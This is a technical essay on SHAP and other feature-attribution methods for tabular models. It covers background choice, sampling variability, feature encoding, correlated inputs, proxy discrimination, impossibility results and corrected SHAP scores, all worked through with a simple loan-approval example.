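The background data decide which average the prediction is compared with. The loan rule and the applicant with high income and low debt stay the same in every row of this table:

| Background data | Average output | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of applicant, equally common | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Only people with high income, debt evenly split | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
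| One person with neither point | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only people with both points | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, everyone in the background has a high income, so learning that this applicant has one too doesn't change the expected prediction. Income therefore gets a score of zero, even though the rule would refuse the applicant without a high income. The score is correct if the question is why this applicant did better than other people with high incomes.

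Users sometimes want to ask that question. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a refused applicant could use a background that matches them on everything they can't change, such as age. Only the other features can then receive a score.

The same background can hide faults. With it, SHAP gives income a score of zero and debt a score of about 0.003 for the neuron that relies almost only on income. The evenly split background made this fault obvious, but the scores no longer show it because no background record has a low income. A developer who suspects that a model relies too heavily on a feature should check that the feature varies in the background data.

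Using a single "neutral" record as the background still requires choosing one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral point, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the scores. For the loan rule, an average applicant would have a value of 1/2 for both high income and low debt. The written code requires both values to be exactly 1, so it rejects this imaginary applicant. With this applicant as the background, income and debt get 1/2 each, whereas averaging over the four real kinds of applicant gives them 3/8 each. The two methods agree for models that just add up their inputs, but can differ for other models.

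The meaning of zero can also depend on what is being modeled. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies Shapley values to models of physical systems. In a model of heat, filling a hidden cell with zero means that the cell has no heat, but in a model of fluid moving through rock, it means that nothing can flow through the cell. On two problems, the study's faithfulness score was nearly the same with a zero background as with a mean background, so a poorly chosen background may still get a good score.

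*OperatorSHAP* and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) both recommend reporting the background along with the scores. This is sensible, since a reader who sees only a score of zero for income can't tell which row of the table it came from.

### KernelSHAP and the cost of every coalition

An exact calculation for n features has to consider 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 4,096 for 12 features and more than a billion for 30. The model has to run once per background record for each coalition. For most models, the software therefore evaluates a sample of coalitions and estimates the scores.

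KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for doing this with any model, fits a linear surrogate to altered inputs, as LIME does, and uses its coefficients as the scores. The difference is in the weights. LIME's user chooses a kernel width, while Lundberg and Lee derived the one set of weights that makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values:

```
weight = (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )
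```

Here s is the number of features in the coalition and C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME's weights only decrease with distance from the original, but SHAP's weights rise again when almost all the features are missing. Small coalitions show what a feature does by itself, and large ones show what it adds to nearly all the others.

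The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. The surrogate therefore has to match the model exactly on both, which guarantees completeness. For the loan rule with the evenly split background, the surrogate must give 1/4 when neither feature is known and 1 when both are. The best linear fit to the remaining two coalitions gives income and debt 3/8 each. It predicts 5/8 when only one feature is known, but the true value is 1/2. KernelSHAP's surrogate is therefore no better than LIME's at representing an `and`, even though its scores add up.

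In tests on two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy. They also asked people to divide credit in two small made-up cases. In one, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. The most common answers were much closer to SHAP's scores than to LIME's. This suggests people find the Shapley division natural when they already understand a simple model, but Lundberg and Lee didn't test whether SHAP helps people understand a complicated one.

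### TreeSHAP

Many models for tables of data are collections of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which calculates exact scores for a tree without sampling coalitions or going through them one by one. Because Shapley values add up across models, an input's score for the whole collection is the sum of its scores for each tree.

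TreeSHAP sends all the coalitions down the tree together. Where the tree checks income, the coalitions that include income follow the applicant's branch. The others go down both branches, weighted by the share of training records that went each way. The algorithm counts the coalitions of each size, because the Shapley formula weights them by size, and adds up their contributions at the leaves.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compare the worst-case costs:

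```
every coalition separately:  T · L · M · 2^M
TreeSHAP:                    T · L · D²
```

T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, M the number of features and D the greatest depth. The number of features no longer appears in an exponent. TreeSHAP made it practical to score both single features and pairs of features, which show how much of the credit is joint. For one kidney disease dataset, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that work with any model would have needed almost two days of processor time for low-noise scores of single features, and more than three years for scores of every pair.

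It also corrected an older shortcut for trees, which gave each feature the change in average output when the tree checked it. For a tree that checks income and then debt, the shortcut gives income 1/4 and debt 1/2, the same uneven division as before. Features near the top of a tree got too little credit, although training usually puts the most useful features there.

Exact scores still depend on the background. The standard version of TreeSHAP takes its background from the training records that reached each branch, while a second version uses records the user supplies. The two can give different scores for the same prediction, even though neither has sampling error.

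### How much the scores change between runs

For other kinds of model, a common shortcut is to use only about 100 background records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeating the calculation with a new draw of 100 records, keeping the same model and the same person. In one example, a model confidently predicted that a loan applicant was a bad risk. The top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

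That was an extreme case, and the results varied widely between datasets. On two small datasets, one about credit and one about diabetes, a neural network's leading feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. On a larger credit dataset of 45,000 records, it stayed first in only 70.2%, and two runs for the same person disagreed about the leading feature 42.9% of the time. This dataset has ten features, so the budget of 1,024 coalitions was enough to cover every possible combination of them. The disagreement presumably came mostly from the background records.

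The scores changed very little between runs. By the study's measure of overall distance, practically no pair of runs differed more than its random reference. But a tiny change can reorder features with nearly equal scores, and people usually read an explanation as a ranked list. The order could change even when the model's prediction was confident.

One popular remedy is to summarise the background data by the centres of clusters found with K-means. This made repeated runs agree much better, but often on different scores from those that the full background gave. For a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-background result by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly drawn records. Cluster centres are a different background, so the scores are more consistent but compare the prediction with a different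 baseline. Running SHAP several times with random records, or with more of them, takes longer but doesn't hide the problem.

### How encoding changes the scores

The Shapley value divides credit among columns of data, so the result depends on how someone chose to define the columns. Suppose the lender records high income as two columns, a good salary and a permanent contract, and requires both. If an applicant who meets these two conditions and the debt condition is compared with a person who meets none of the three, each column gets 1/3 of the credit, which gives income 2/3 in total and debt 1/3. When income was a single column, the same comparison gave income and debt 1/2 each.

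Hwang, Bell and colleagues measured such effects on US census data in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025). In one case, grouping ages into 12 equal ranges moved age from first to fifth place in a person's explanation, although the model had not changed. When the researchers also retrained the model on grouped ages, age moved by up to 20 places for some people. They showed that a company could exploit this to make a model look less dependent on a protected characteristic. On one dataset, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the score for race almost to zero.

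A shift like this could also come from random variation between runs, or from the model predicting differently when it receives rounded ages. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured both effects and made the same comparison for LIME. Patel trained a random forest on a 1994 census extract to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the trained model, Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range. There were three, five or ten ranges, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, which made six versions of the data.

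Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people in every version. KernelSHAP used 40 background records and 1,500 of the 4,096 possible coalitions, with three repeats, and LIME used 5,000 samples, with five repeats. Patel also reran both methods on the original ages to measure how much the scores change when only the random seed differs.

| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
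| Versions in which age's score changed by more than the rerun variation | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Typical change, as a multiple of the rerun variation | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
| Lowest typical rank correlation with the original order of features | 0.979 | 0.986 |

LIME passed the test only with three age ranges, the coarsest grouping. As a share of all the scores in an explanation, KernelSHAP's change was 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's, but LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's between reruns. Without the reruns, LIME's small changes could easily have been mistaken for effects of the rounding.

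The largest multiple, 59, is high because KernelSHAP's rerun variation was tiny. The typical change behind it was about 0.02, on a scale where the model's output runs from 0 to 1. The three most important features typically stayed the same in every version, so someone reading only those would probably not notice the change, but it would matter to someone comparing the sizes of two scores.

This result isn't directly comparable to the shifts of up to 20 places in the 2025 study, although it looks milder. That study split each categorical feature into separate yes-or-no columns, so its ranking had many more places. Patel kept each categorical feature in one column and had only 12 features, so no feature could have moved more than 11 places.

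Rounding the ages had little effect on the predictions. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, and the area under the ROC curve, a measure of the model's overall accuracy, fell from 0.9138 to 0.9097 at worst. Yet 45% to 94% of people, depending on the version, kept the same predicted class but had an unusually large change in KernelSHAP's score for age. A developer who checks only accuracy after changing the data preparation would miss the changes in the scores.

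It's less clear that KernelSHAP is the more fragile method. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, rounding the ages before they reach a fixed model is the same as explaining that model for a person with a rounded age, against a background of rounded ages. Some of the change in the explanation is therefore a correct response to a different input. Completeness may add to that change, because any shift in the prediction or the average must appear in the scores, whereas in LIME the surrogate's constant can absorb it. LIME might also respond less because it fits a straight line across several age ranges, which would smooth out the steps between them. The experiment can't separate these causes, and it covers one feature, one dataset and one kind of model.

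In all 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations, the scores added up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, within a computer's normal rounding error. KernelSHAP forces the scores to add up this way with any background data or encoding, so a correct total is not evidence that the developer chose either one well.

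## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated

SHAP's standard method fills in missing features from background records without checking whether the values fit the features it has kept. Suppose a lender's model uses age and education, and the applicant is 17. If SHAP keeps the age and takes the education from the record of a 45-year-old with a doctorate, the model scores a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The training data contain nobody like that, so the model had no similar examples from which to learn what to predict, but SHAP still uses its prediction to calculate the explanation.

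LIME has the same problem with tabular data because it samples each column separately. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that methods that assume features are independent can give very wrong explanations when they aren't, even for a linear model. They propose filling in only values that fit the known features. This avoids the impossible applicant, but it can credit a feature that the model never uses.

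### Two ways to fill in a missing value

Researchers call the standard method marginal, because it draws the missing values from their overall distribution, whatever the known features are. The conditional method draws them from the distribution among similar cases, so a 17-year-old gets the education that 17-year-olds have. The two methods assign different values to a coalition S, the set of known features:

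```
marginal:     v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
conditional:  v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]
```

E stands for the average, x_S for the applicant's values of the known features, and X_rest for the randomly drawn values of the others. The vertical bar means "given that". Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree in general only if the features are independent. The rest of the Shapley calculation is the same for both.

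Suppose a model's output is x1, and the data contain a second feature, x2, that is an exact copy of x1. Both features average 0 in the background data and equal 1 for the applicant.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x2 is known and x1 is not. The marginal method draws x1 from the whole background, where it averages 0. The conditional method draws x1 only from cases where x2 is 1, so x1 is also 1. Under the marginal method, x1 adds 1 whether it comes first or second and x2 adds nothing, so the scores are 1 and 0. Under the conditional method, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1/2. Conditional SHAP therefore gives half the credit to x2, which the model doesn't use, although the scores still add up to 1.

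Weaker correlations move less credit. If the two features follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and a correlation of 0.2, and the applicant still has a 1 for both, conditional SHAP gives 0.9 to x1 and 0.1 to x2.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal average, which was much easier to compute. Aas and colleagues set out to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP should be defined with the marginal average instead.

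Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of a real person from the number that someone enters into a model. A person's age affects how much education they can have, but anyone can change the model's age field without changing its education field, and the output depends only on the values in the fields. They conclude that to measure an input's effect on the output, one should set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the marginal method does. They use an exact copy of a feature, as in the table, to show that a feature can have a conditional score above zero even if the model doesn't depend on it.

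*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on what the explanation is for. It calls marginal scores true to the model because they give credit only to features the model uses, and conditional scores true to the data because they also reflect which features carry the same information. In one example, a linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero, but it received conditional credit because it is correlated with the inputs.

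To test the marginal scores, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the company LendingClub. They replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average value, in the order of their SHAP scores. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal scores. This result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model, the marginal score is

```
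score = coefficient × (applicant's value − average value)
```

which is exactly how much the model's total changes when the average replaces the applicant's value. Still, it confirms that marginal scores describe the model's own arithmetic.

The conditional scores did better in an example from biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional scores ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because they gave some of the credit for the genes in the model to correlated genes that had been dropped. This would help a biologist decide which genes to test next, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which genes the model uses.

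A score that is true to the data can still mislead about causes. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 125 is typical of both a healthy patient who has eaten 100 grams and a diabetic who has eaten nothing. For a given reading, a bigger breakfast therefore means diabetes is less likely, and the Shapley value makes carbohydrates look protective. A good model should use breakfast this way, though a developer might mistake it for a fault. Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that uses knowledge of causes and gives breakfast no credit. This correctly reflects that breakfast does not cause diabetes in the example, but it would hide the model's use of breakfast.

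Suppose that high income and low debt always go together in the background data, so that half the applicants have both and half have neither. For an applicant with both, conditional SHAP gives income and debt about 1/4 each, whichever of the lender's two neurons it is applied to. Marginal SHAP also gives 1/4 each for the neuron that learned the rule, but it gives income 0.49 and debt 0.002 for the neuron that relies almost only on income. It exposes this fault only because it runs the neurons on an applicant with high income and high debt, a combination that doesn't occur in the background data.

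Unrealistic queries can also produce scores that say little about real cases. These three models give the same output whenever x2 is a copy of x1:

| Model | Marginal scores for x1 and x2 | Conditional scores for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 101·x1 − 100·x2 | 101 and −100 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The scores of 101 and −100 are accurate, and they show that the model would fail badly if the two features ever differed. But as long as the features stay equal, the scores describe two large effects that always offset each other. Conditional SHAP gives all three models the same scores.

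Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Integrated Gradients* that researchers still disagree about whether attributions should take dependence between inputs into account. They prefer attributions that do when the aim is to understand the process behind the data. There is less disagreement about debugging. Michiels and colleagues say that their own method, like conditional and causal SHAP, is not meant for finding a model's peculiarities. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, which compared eight versions of SHAP, also found that conditional scores reflect correlations in the data rather than the model's behaviour. A developer looking for a fault should therefore normally start with marginal scores and check how much they depend on combinations of input values that could never occur.

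### The Bank of England staff simulation

Correlation may also make explanations less accurate in ordinary use. Cickovic and Serafino, writing in a personal capacity, measured this with artificial data in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff. They created two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

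Cickovic and Serafino trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network on each dataset. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe a model as a whole. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when someone shuffles a feature's values. For the top ten features, they compared each ranking with the true weights they had used to create the data. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

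The rank correlation was close to 1 for all the methods when features were independent, but when features were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the correlation was negative in some runs. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest true weights dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour.

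The simulation doesn't quite show that, because it compares the rankings with the process that created the data, not with the models. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, distinguish whether the model describes the data correctly from whether the explanation describes the model correctly. A failure at either step can make a ranking disagree with the true weights. For example, if the true process uses only x1, but x2 always equals x1, a model that computes 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 still predicts perfectly. Marginal SHAP gives each feature 1/2, which correctly describes the model even though the true process doesn't use x2.

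Models probably do spread their weight this way. A random forest chooses a feature for each split using random samples of the data, so it can split on a feature that has no true weight but is correlated with one that does. A developer would want an explanation to show this.

The linear regression's coefficients are visible, so a reader can check what the model learned separately from how well SHAP explains it. With 50,000 rows, the regression should recover the true weights closely. If the noise varies as much as a single feature, the typical error in a feature's coefficient is about 0.004 when the features are independent, and only about 0.014 when the other features explain 90% of the feature's variation. By the formula for linear models, ranking equally spread features by the average size of their marginal SHAP scores should then give almost the correct order, even when the features are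 correlated. If SHAP ranked them badly for this model, the likely causes would be much noisier data, a few extreme correlations or the way the software calculated the scores. Comparing each ranking with the fitted coefficients would test the explanation, but Cickovic and Serafino compare rankings only with the weights that created the data.

A third possibility is that the explanation is accurate but measures something other than a feature's true effect. Ragodos and colleagues compared SHAP scores for individual loan applicants with the true effects in a simulated dataset, and found that SHAP ranked the features no better than random scores did. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score depends on how far the applicant is from the average on that feature, so an important feature scores almost zero for someone who is average on it. Dividing the scores by that distance raised their mean rank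 correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. Removing the main dependencies between features improved the match further, but this required training a new model, so the improvement could have come from the model, the explanation or both.

The Bank staff's simulation is therefore good evidence against using these rankings to learn what drives defaults or prices in the world, but weaker evidence that the rankings are wrong about the models.

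### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to explain groups of features. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the Shapley values of features that depend on one another, so that an applicant's loan amount and monthly repayment, for instance, would share one score. In the example with the exact copy, the group's total is 1 with either method and for all three models in the table. Another approach, the Owen value, uses the groups in the calculation itself, which leaves fewer coalitions to evaluate.

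Grouping correlated inputs hides detail. If the lender grouped income with debt, both neurons would get the same total of about 1/2, and the explanation would no longer show the fault. Someone also has to choose the groups. Cickovic and Serafino recommend groups such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, but warn that finding meaningful ones among many correlated variables can become a research project in itself.

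Conditional SHAP keeps a separate score for each feature, but it requires the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of known ones. Aas and colleagues estimate these distributions by assuming a convenient shape, such as a normal distribution, or by giving more weight to similar training records. For the gene data, Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a laptop to estimate the conditional scores from 1,000 samples. They got similar results in seconds by training an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated features, and using marginal scores.

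Estimates of conditional scores are also less certain. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a fast approximation agreed with a slower reference calculation on the leading feature 80% of the time for marginal scores, but only 63% of the time for conditional ones. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that existing software for conditional importance doesn't provide confidence intervals with established coverage, so a user can't easily tell a real difference between two features from an estimation error.

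Causal versions of SHAP use a graph of which features influence which others. In the age and education example, the graph would have an arrow from age to education, so changing the age would change the education value the method fills in. Most projects have no such graph, so *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns one from the data, using statistical tests to find which features remain related once others are known. Several graphs can fit the same data, so it averages the estimated effects over the graphs that fit.

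Causal SHAP has a more serious problem for debugging. Ng and colleagues prove that it gives a score of zero to any feature with no causal path to the real outcome, and they present this as an advantage. But a model may rely on a spurious signal, an input pattern that predicts the answer in the training data without having any real connection to it. Causal SHAP would score that input zero however heavily the model relied on it, hiding one of the main faults a developer might be looking for.

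Long computing times have kept most tests of these methods small. According to Michiels and colleagues, the original study of causal Shapley values tested seven features, while Aas and colleagues used three to ten in their simulations and 28 in their largest real example. The method in *Causal Integrated Gradients* uses the model's gradients instead of sampling subsets of features, which cut the running time from hours to minutes and let the researchers analyse up to 6,941 genes. It still needs a causal graph, and it works only with differentiable models, which excludes decision trees.

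### Proxies for protected traits

Correlated inputs make discrimination hard to find, because a model can treat groups differently without using race or gender as an input. It can instead use a proxy, which is a feature correlated with a protected trait. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can reveal it through a combination of visits. Deleting the protected trait from the data is therefore not enough to prevent discrimination.

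If the model doesn't read the protected trait, marginal SHAP correctly gives the trait a score of zero, but this doesn't show that the model treats groups equally. A trait that the model does read can also have a low score despite unequal results. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports that in a neural network trained on US census records, race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010 but a demographic parity ratio of 0.564. This ratio divides one group's rate of favourable predictions by another's, so if 25% of one group received a favourable prediction, only about 14% of the other did. The paper suggests that race acts through proxies, which is plausible, but the ratio doesn't show which features cause the difference.

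Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional SHAP could help find features that stand in for a trait such as race, because it can give credit to a trait that isn't an input to the model. If a model used only postcode, and postcode revealed race perfectly, conditional SHAP would give race half the credit. But it would also give race some credit if the model used income for a legitimate reason and income differed between racial groups. The score shows that information overlaps, and a person still has to decide whether using the feature is justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also find these stand-in features.

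Lenders screen their variables for proxies. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), they often keep green, yellow and red lists, and must choose between dropping a suspect variable, which makes the model less accurate, and keeping it at some regulatory risk. Such lists work best for single features. To find combinations, an auditor can train a separate model to predict the protected trait from all the other inputs. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) did this with credit records from Taiwan and reports that a model can reconstruct gender from supposedly neutral features such as credit limits. This shows that the inputs contain information about gender, but not how much a particular credit model uses it.

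An audit based on SHAP rankings may also depend on chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. In its example, postcode ranks third in importance in one model but eighth after retraining with a different random seed. The paper recommends averaging the scores over many retrained models. The average is a more stable measure of what the training procedure tends to produce, but an applicant receives a decision from one model, which may rely on postcode more than the others do.

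Developers can also hide discrimination deliberately. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes research in which people built models that make discriminatory decisions but whose explanations look harmless. The paper concludes that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

An auditor therefore needs to compare the decisions themselves across groups, which requires data on the protected trait for many applicants. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, similarly argues in a 2026 policy letter that when discrimination works through proxies, supervisors can't get the system-wide view they need from the notices lenders send to individual applicants. For example, a refused applicant may receive an accurate explanation that mentions only postcode and income, and have no way of knowing that the same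 two features led to refusals for most people in one group.

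## Why an attribution does not say what changing an input would do

An attribution can mislead people about the effect of changing an input even when there is no other input for it to be correlated with. Take a model with a single feature, x, whose values in the background data cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. The model computes f(x) = (x − 0.5)², and its average output is 1/12, or about 0.083. With only one feature, completeness leaves SHAP no choice, and the score has to be the output minus this average:

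| x | Output | SHAP score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.077 | Lowers the output |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.043 | Lowers the output |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | −0.043 | Raises the output |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.077 | Raises the output |

The scores at 0.1 and 0.9 are the same, yet raising x has opposite effects there. If someone took a positive score to mean that raising x raises the output, and a negative score to mean that it lowers the output, they would be right for exactly half of the values between 0 and 1, which is no better than chance. Both scores are correct, since both outputs are 0.077 above average, but they contain no information about the shape of the curve around x.

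The slope of the curve, which is −0.8 at x = 0.1 and 0.8 at x = 0.9, does give the direction of the effect, but it is only reliable for small changes. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.95 increases the output from 0.16 to 0.20, although the slope at 0.1 is negative. LIME has a similar problem. If it doesn't sort the values into bins, the line it fits at x = 0.1 has a slope near −0.8 when the kernel is narrow but is nearly flat when the kernel is wide. The effect of changing an input therefore can't be stated without specifying the size of the change.

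### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem extends far beyond one hand-picked curve. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler parts, the scores it gives the model are the sums of the scores it gives the parts. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the input being explained.

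The theorem treats reading an explanation as a test. A user sees the scores and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near x, such as "raising income slightly raises the output" and "raising income slightly lowers it". Sensitivity is the user's chance of recognising a rise, and specificity is the chance of recognising a fall, each measured on the model where the user does worst. Under the theorem's assumptions,

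```
sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1
```

A person who ignores the scores and answers "rise" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which also add up to 1. No method of reading the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

The proof finds two models that have the same scores but behave in opposite ways. With the background from the first example, and x at 0.5, a curve and its mirror image are enough:

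```
model A:  x²         output at 0.5 = 0.25   average = 1/3   slope at 0.5 = +1
model B:  (1 − x)²   output at 0.5 = 0.25   average = 1/3   slope at 0.5 = −1
```

Both models get a score of about −0.083. A user who sees this score and answers "rise" with probability p is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities of being right add up to 1.

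When x is not in the middle of the range, the mirror image has a different average, so the proof needs a curve that changes direction near x and makes up for the difference elsewhere. The theorem therefore assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to contain such curves, as neural networks easily are, and that the background data include values outside the small region around x. Linear models are not flexible enough. Anyone who knows whether the applicant is above or below average can use the formula given earlier for their SHAP scores to work out whether raising the input would raise or lower the output.

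The scores of the other features don't help either. If the same function of those features is added to models A and B, then by linearity those features get the same scores in both.

An attribution score also doesn't show whether a model responds to a feature at all near x. If a model outputs 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below, x = 0.9 gets a score of 0.5, even though small changes to x there don't affect the output. If a model outputs x itself, x = 0.5 gets a score of zero, even though any change to x changes the output.

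### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how SHAP performs on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested how well scores from several methods predicted the behavior of networks trained on tabular and image data.

On the tabular data, plain gradients and LIME could do better than SHAP. This fits the theorem, which doesn't apply to either of them because their scores don't have to add up to the prediction minus the average. Both can also come close to a local slope. On the images, all the methods were near chance, which the theorem can't explain for gradients and LIME. One possible reason is that an image network's output rises and falls many times as a picture changes, which would make any local slope a poor guide.

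### A regression tree that reverses the credit

With two features, averaging can also give the credit to the wrong one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, demonstrate this with a small regression tree, a decision tree that outputs numbers:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a person with a 1 for both features, the output is 1. It stays at 1 if only feature 2 changes, but rises to 3/2 if feature 1 changes to 0.

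If all four combinations are equally common, SHAP assigns these values to the coalitions:

```
nothing known      v = 3/4
feature 1 known    v = 1
feature 2 known    v = 5/4
both known         v = 1
```

Feature 1 adds 1/4 when it comes first and subtracts 1/4 when it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is 1/4. The scores correctly add up to 1/4, the difference between the prediction and the average, but all of it goes to feature 2, which can't change the prediction.

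Feature 2's score comes from people whose feature 1 is 0, and this person isn't one of them. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, show that this score can be arbitrarily large. They replace the outputs −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α is any nonzero number. Feature 1 then always scores 0 and feature 2 always scores α. With α at 100, the two outputs are −599 and 201, and feature 2 scores 100 for a person whose prediction it cannot affect.

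*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) describes a model that predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student at an invented college does. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts seven if they study arts and come from an urban household, four if they study arts and come from a non-urban household, and none if they don't study arts. For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, the model therefore predicts one. SHAP gives this student's honours status a score of 0, the urban household 0.083 and the field of study −0.5. Someone who read these scores as reasons would conclude that studying sciences lowered the prediction, but it would still be one if the student switched to arts.

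The problem also arises in models without the abrupt jumps in output seen in these tiny examples. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two features, where the features and the output can take any value in a range. The output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Again, the only feature that can change the prediction gets a score of zero, while the other gets a nonzero score.

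How often this happens in ordinary models is harder to say. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues ran SHAP on every possible input of six small decision trees. In 43 of the 112 cases, a feature that could not matter to the prediction got a larger score, ignoring signs, than one that could. The trees came from an earlier paper about such failures, so the proportion is not an estimate for the models that lenders or hospitals use. For a decisive feature to score exactly zero, its positive and negative contributions must cancel exactly, which would be rare by chance, but its score can be too low without that.

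### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but change the value of a coalition. A coalition has a value of 1 if fixing its features at the person's values guarantees the same output whatever the other features are, and 0 if it doesn't. For the person with a 1 for both features in the regression tree, fixing feature 1 alone guarantees the output but fixing feature 2 alone does not, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, in general, a feature has a corrected score of zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

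The correction removes the reversed credit, but the corrected scores still don't show what a change would do. The lender's rule makes this clear:

| Applicant | SHAP: income, debt | Corrected: income, debt | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt (approved) | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/2, 1/2 | Changing either one |
| High income, high debt (refused) | 1/8, −3/8 | 0, 1 | Lowering the debt |
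| Low income, high debt (refused) | −1/8, −1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 | Changing both |

The corrected scores clearly show that the applicant in the middle row only has to lower the debt. But they are identical for the approved applicant and the applicant with neither point, although reversing the decision would take one change for the first and two for the second.

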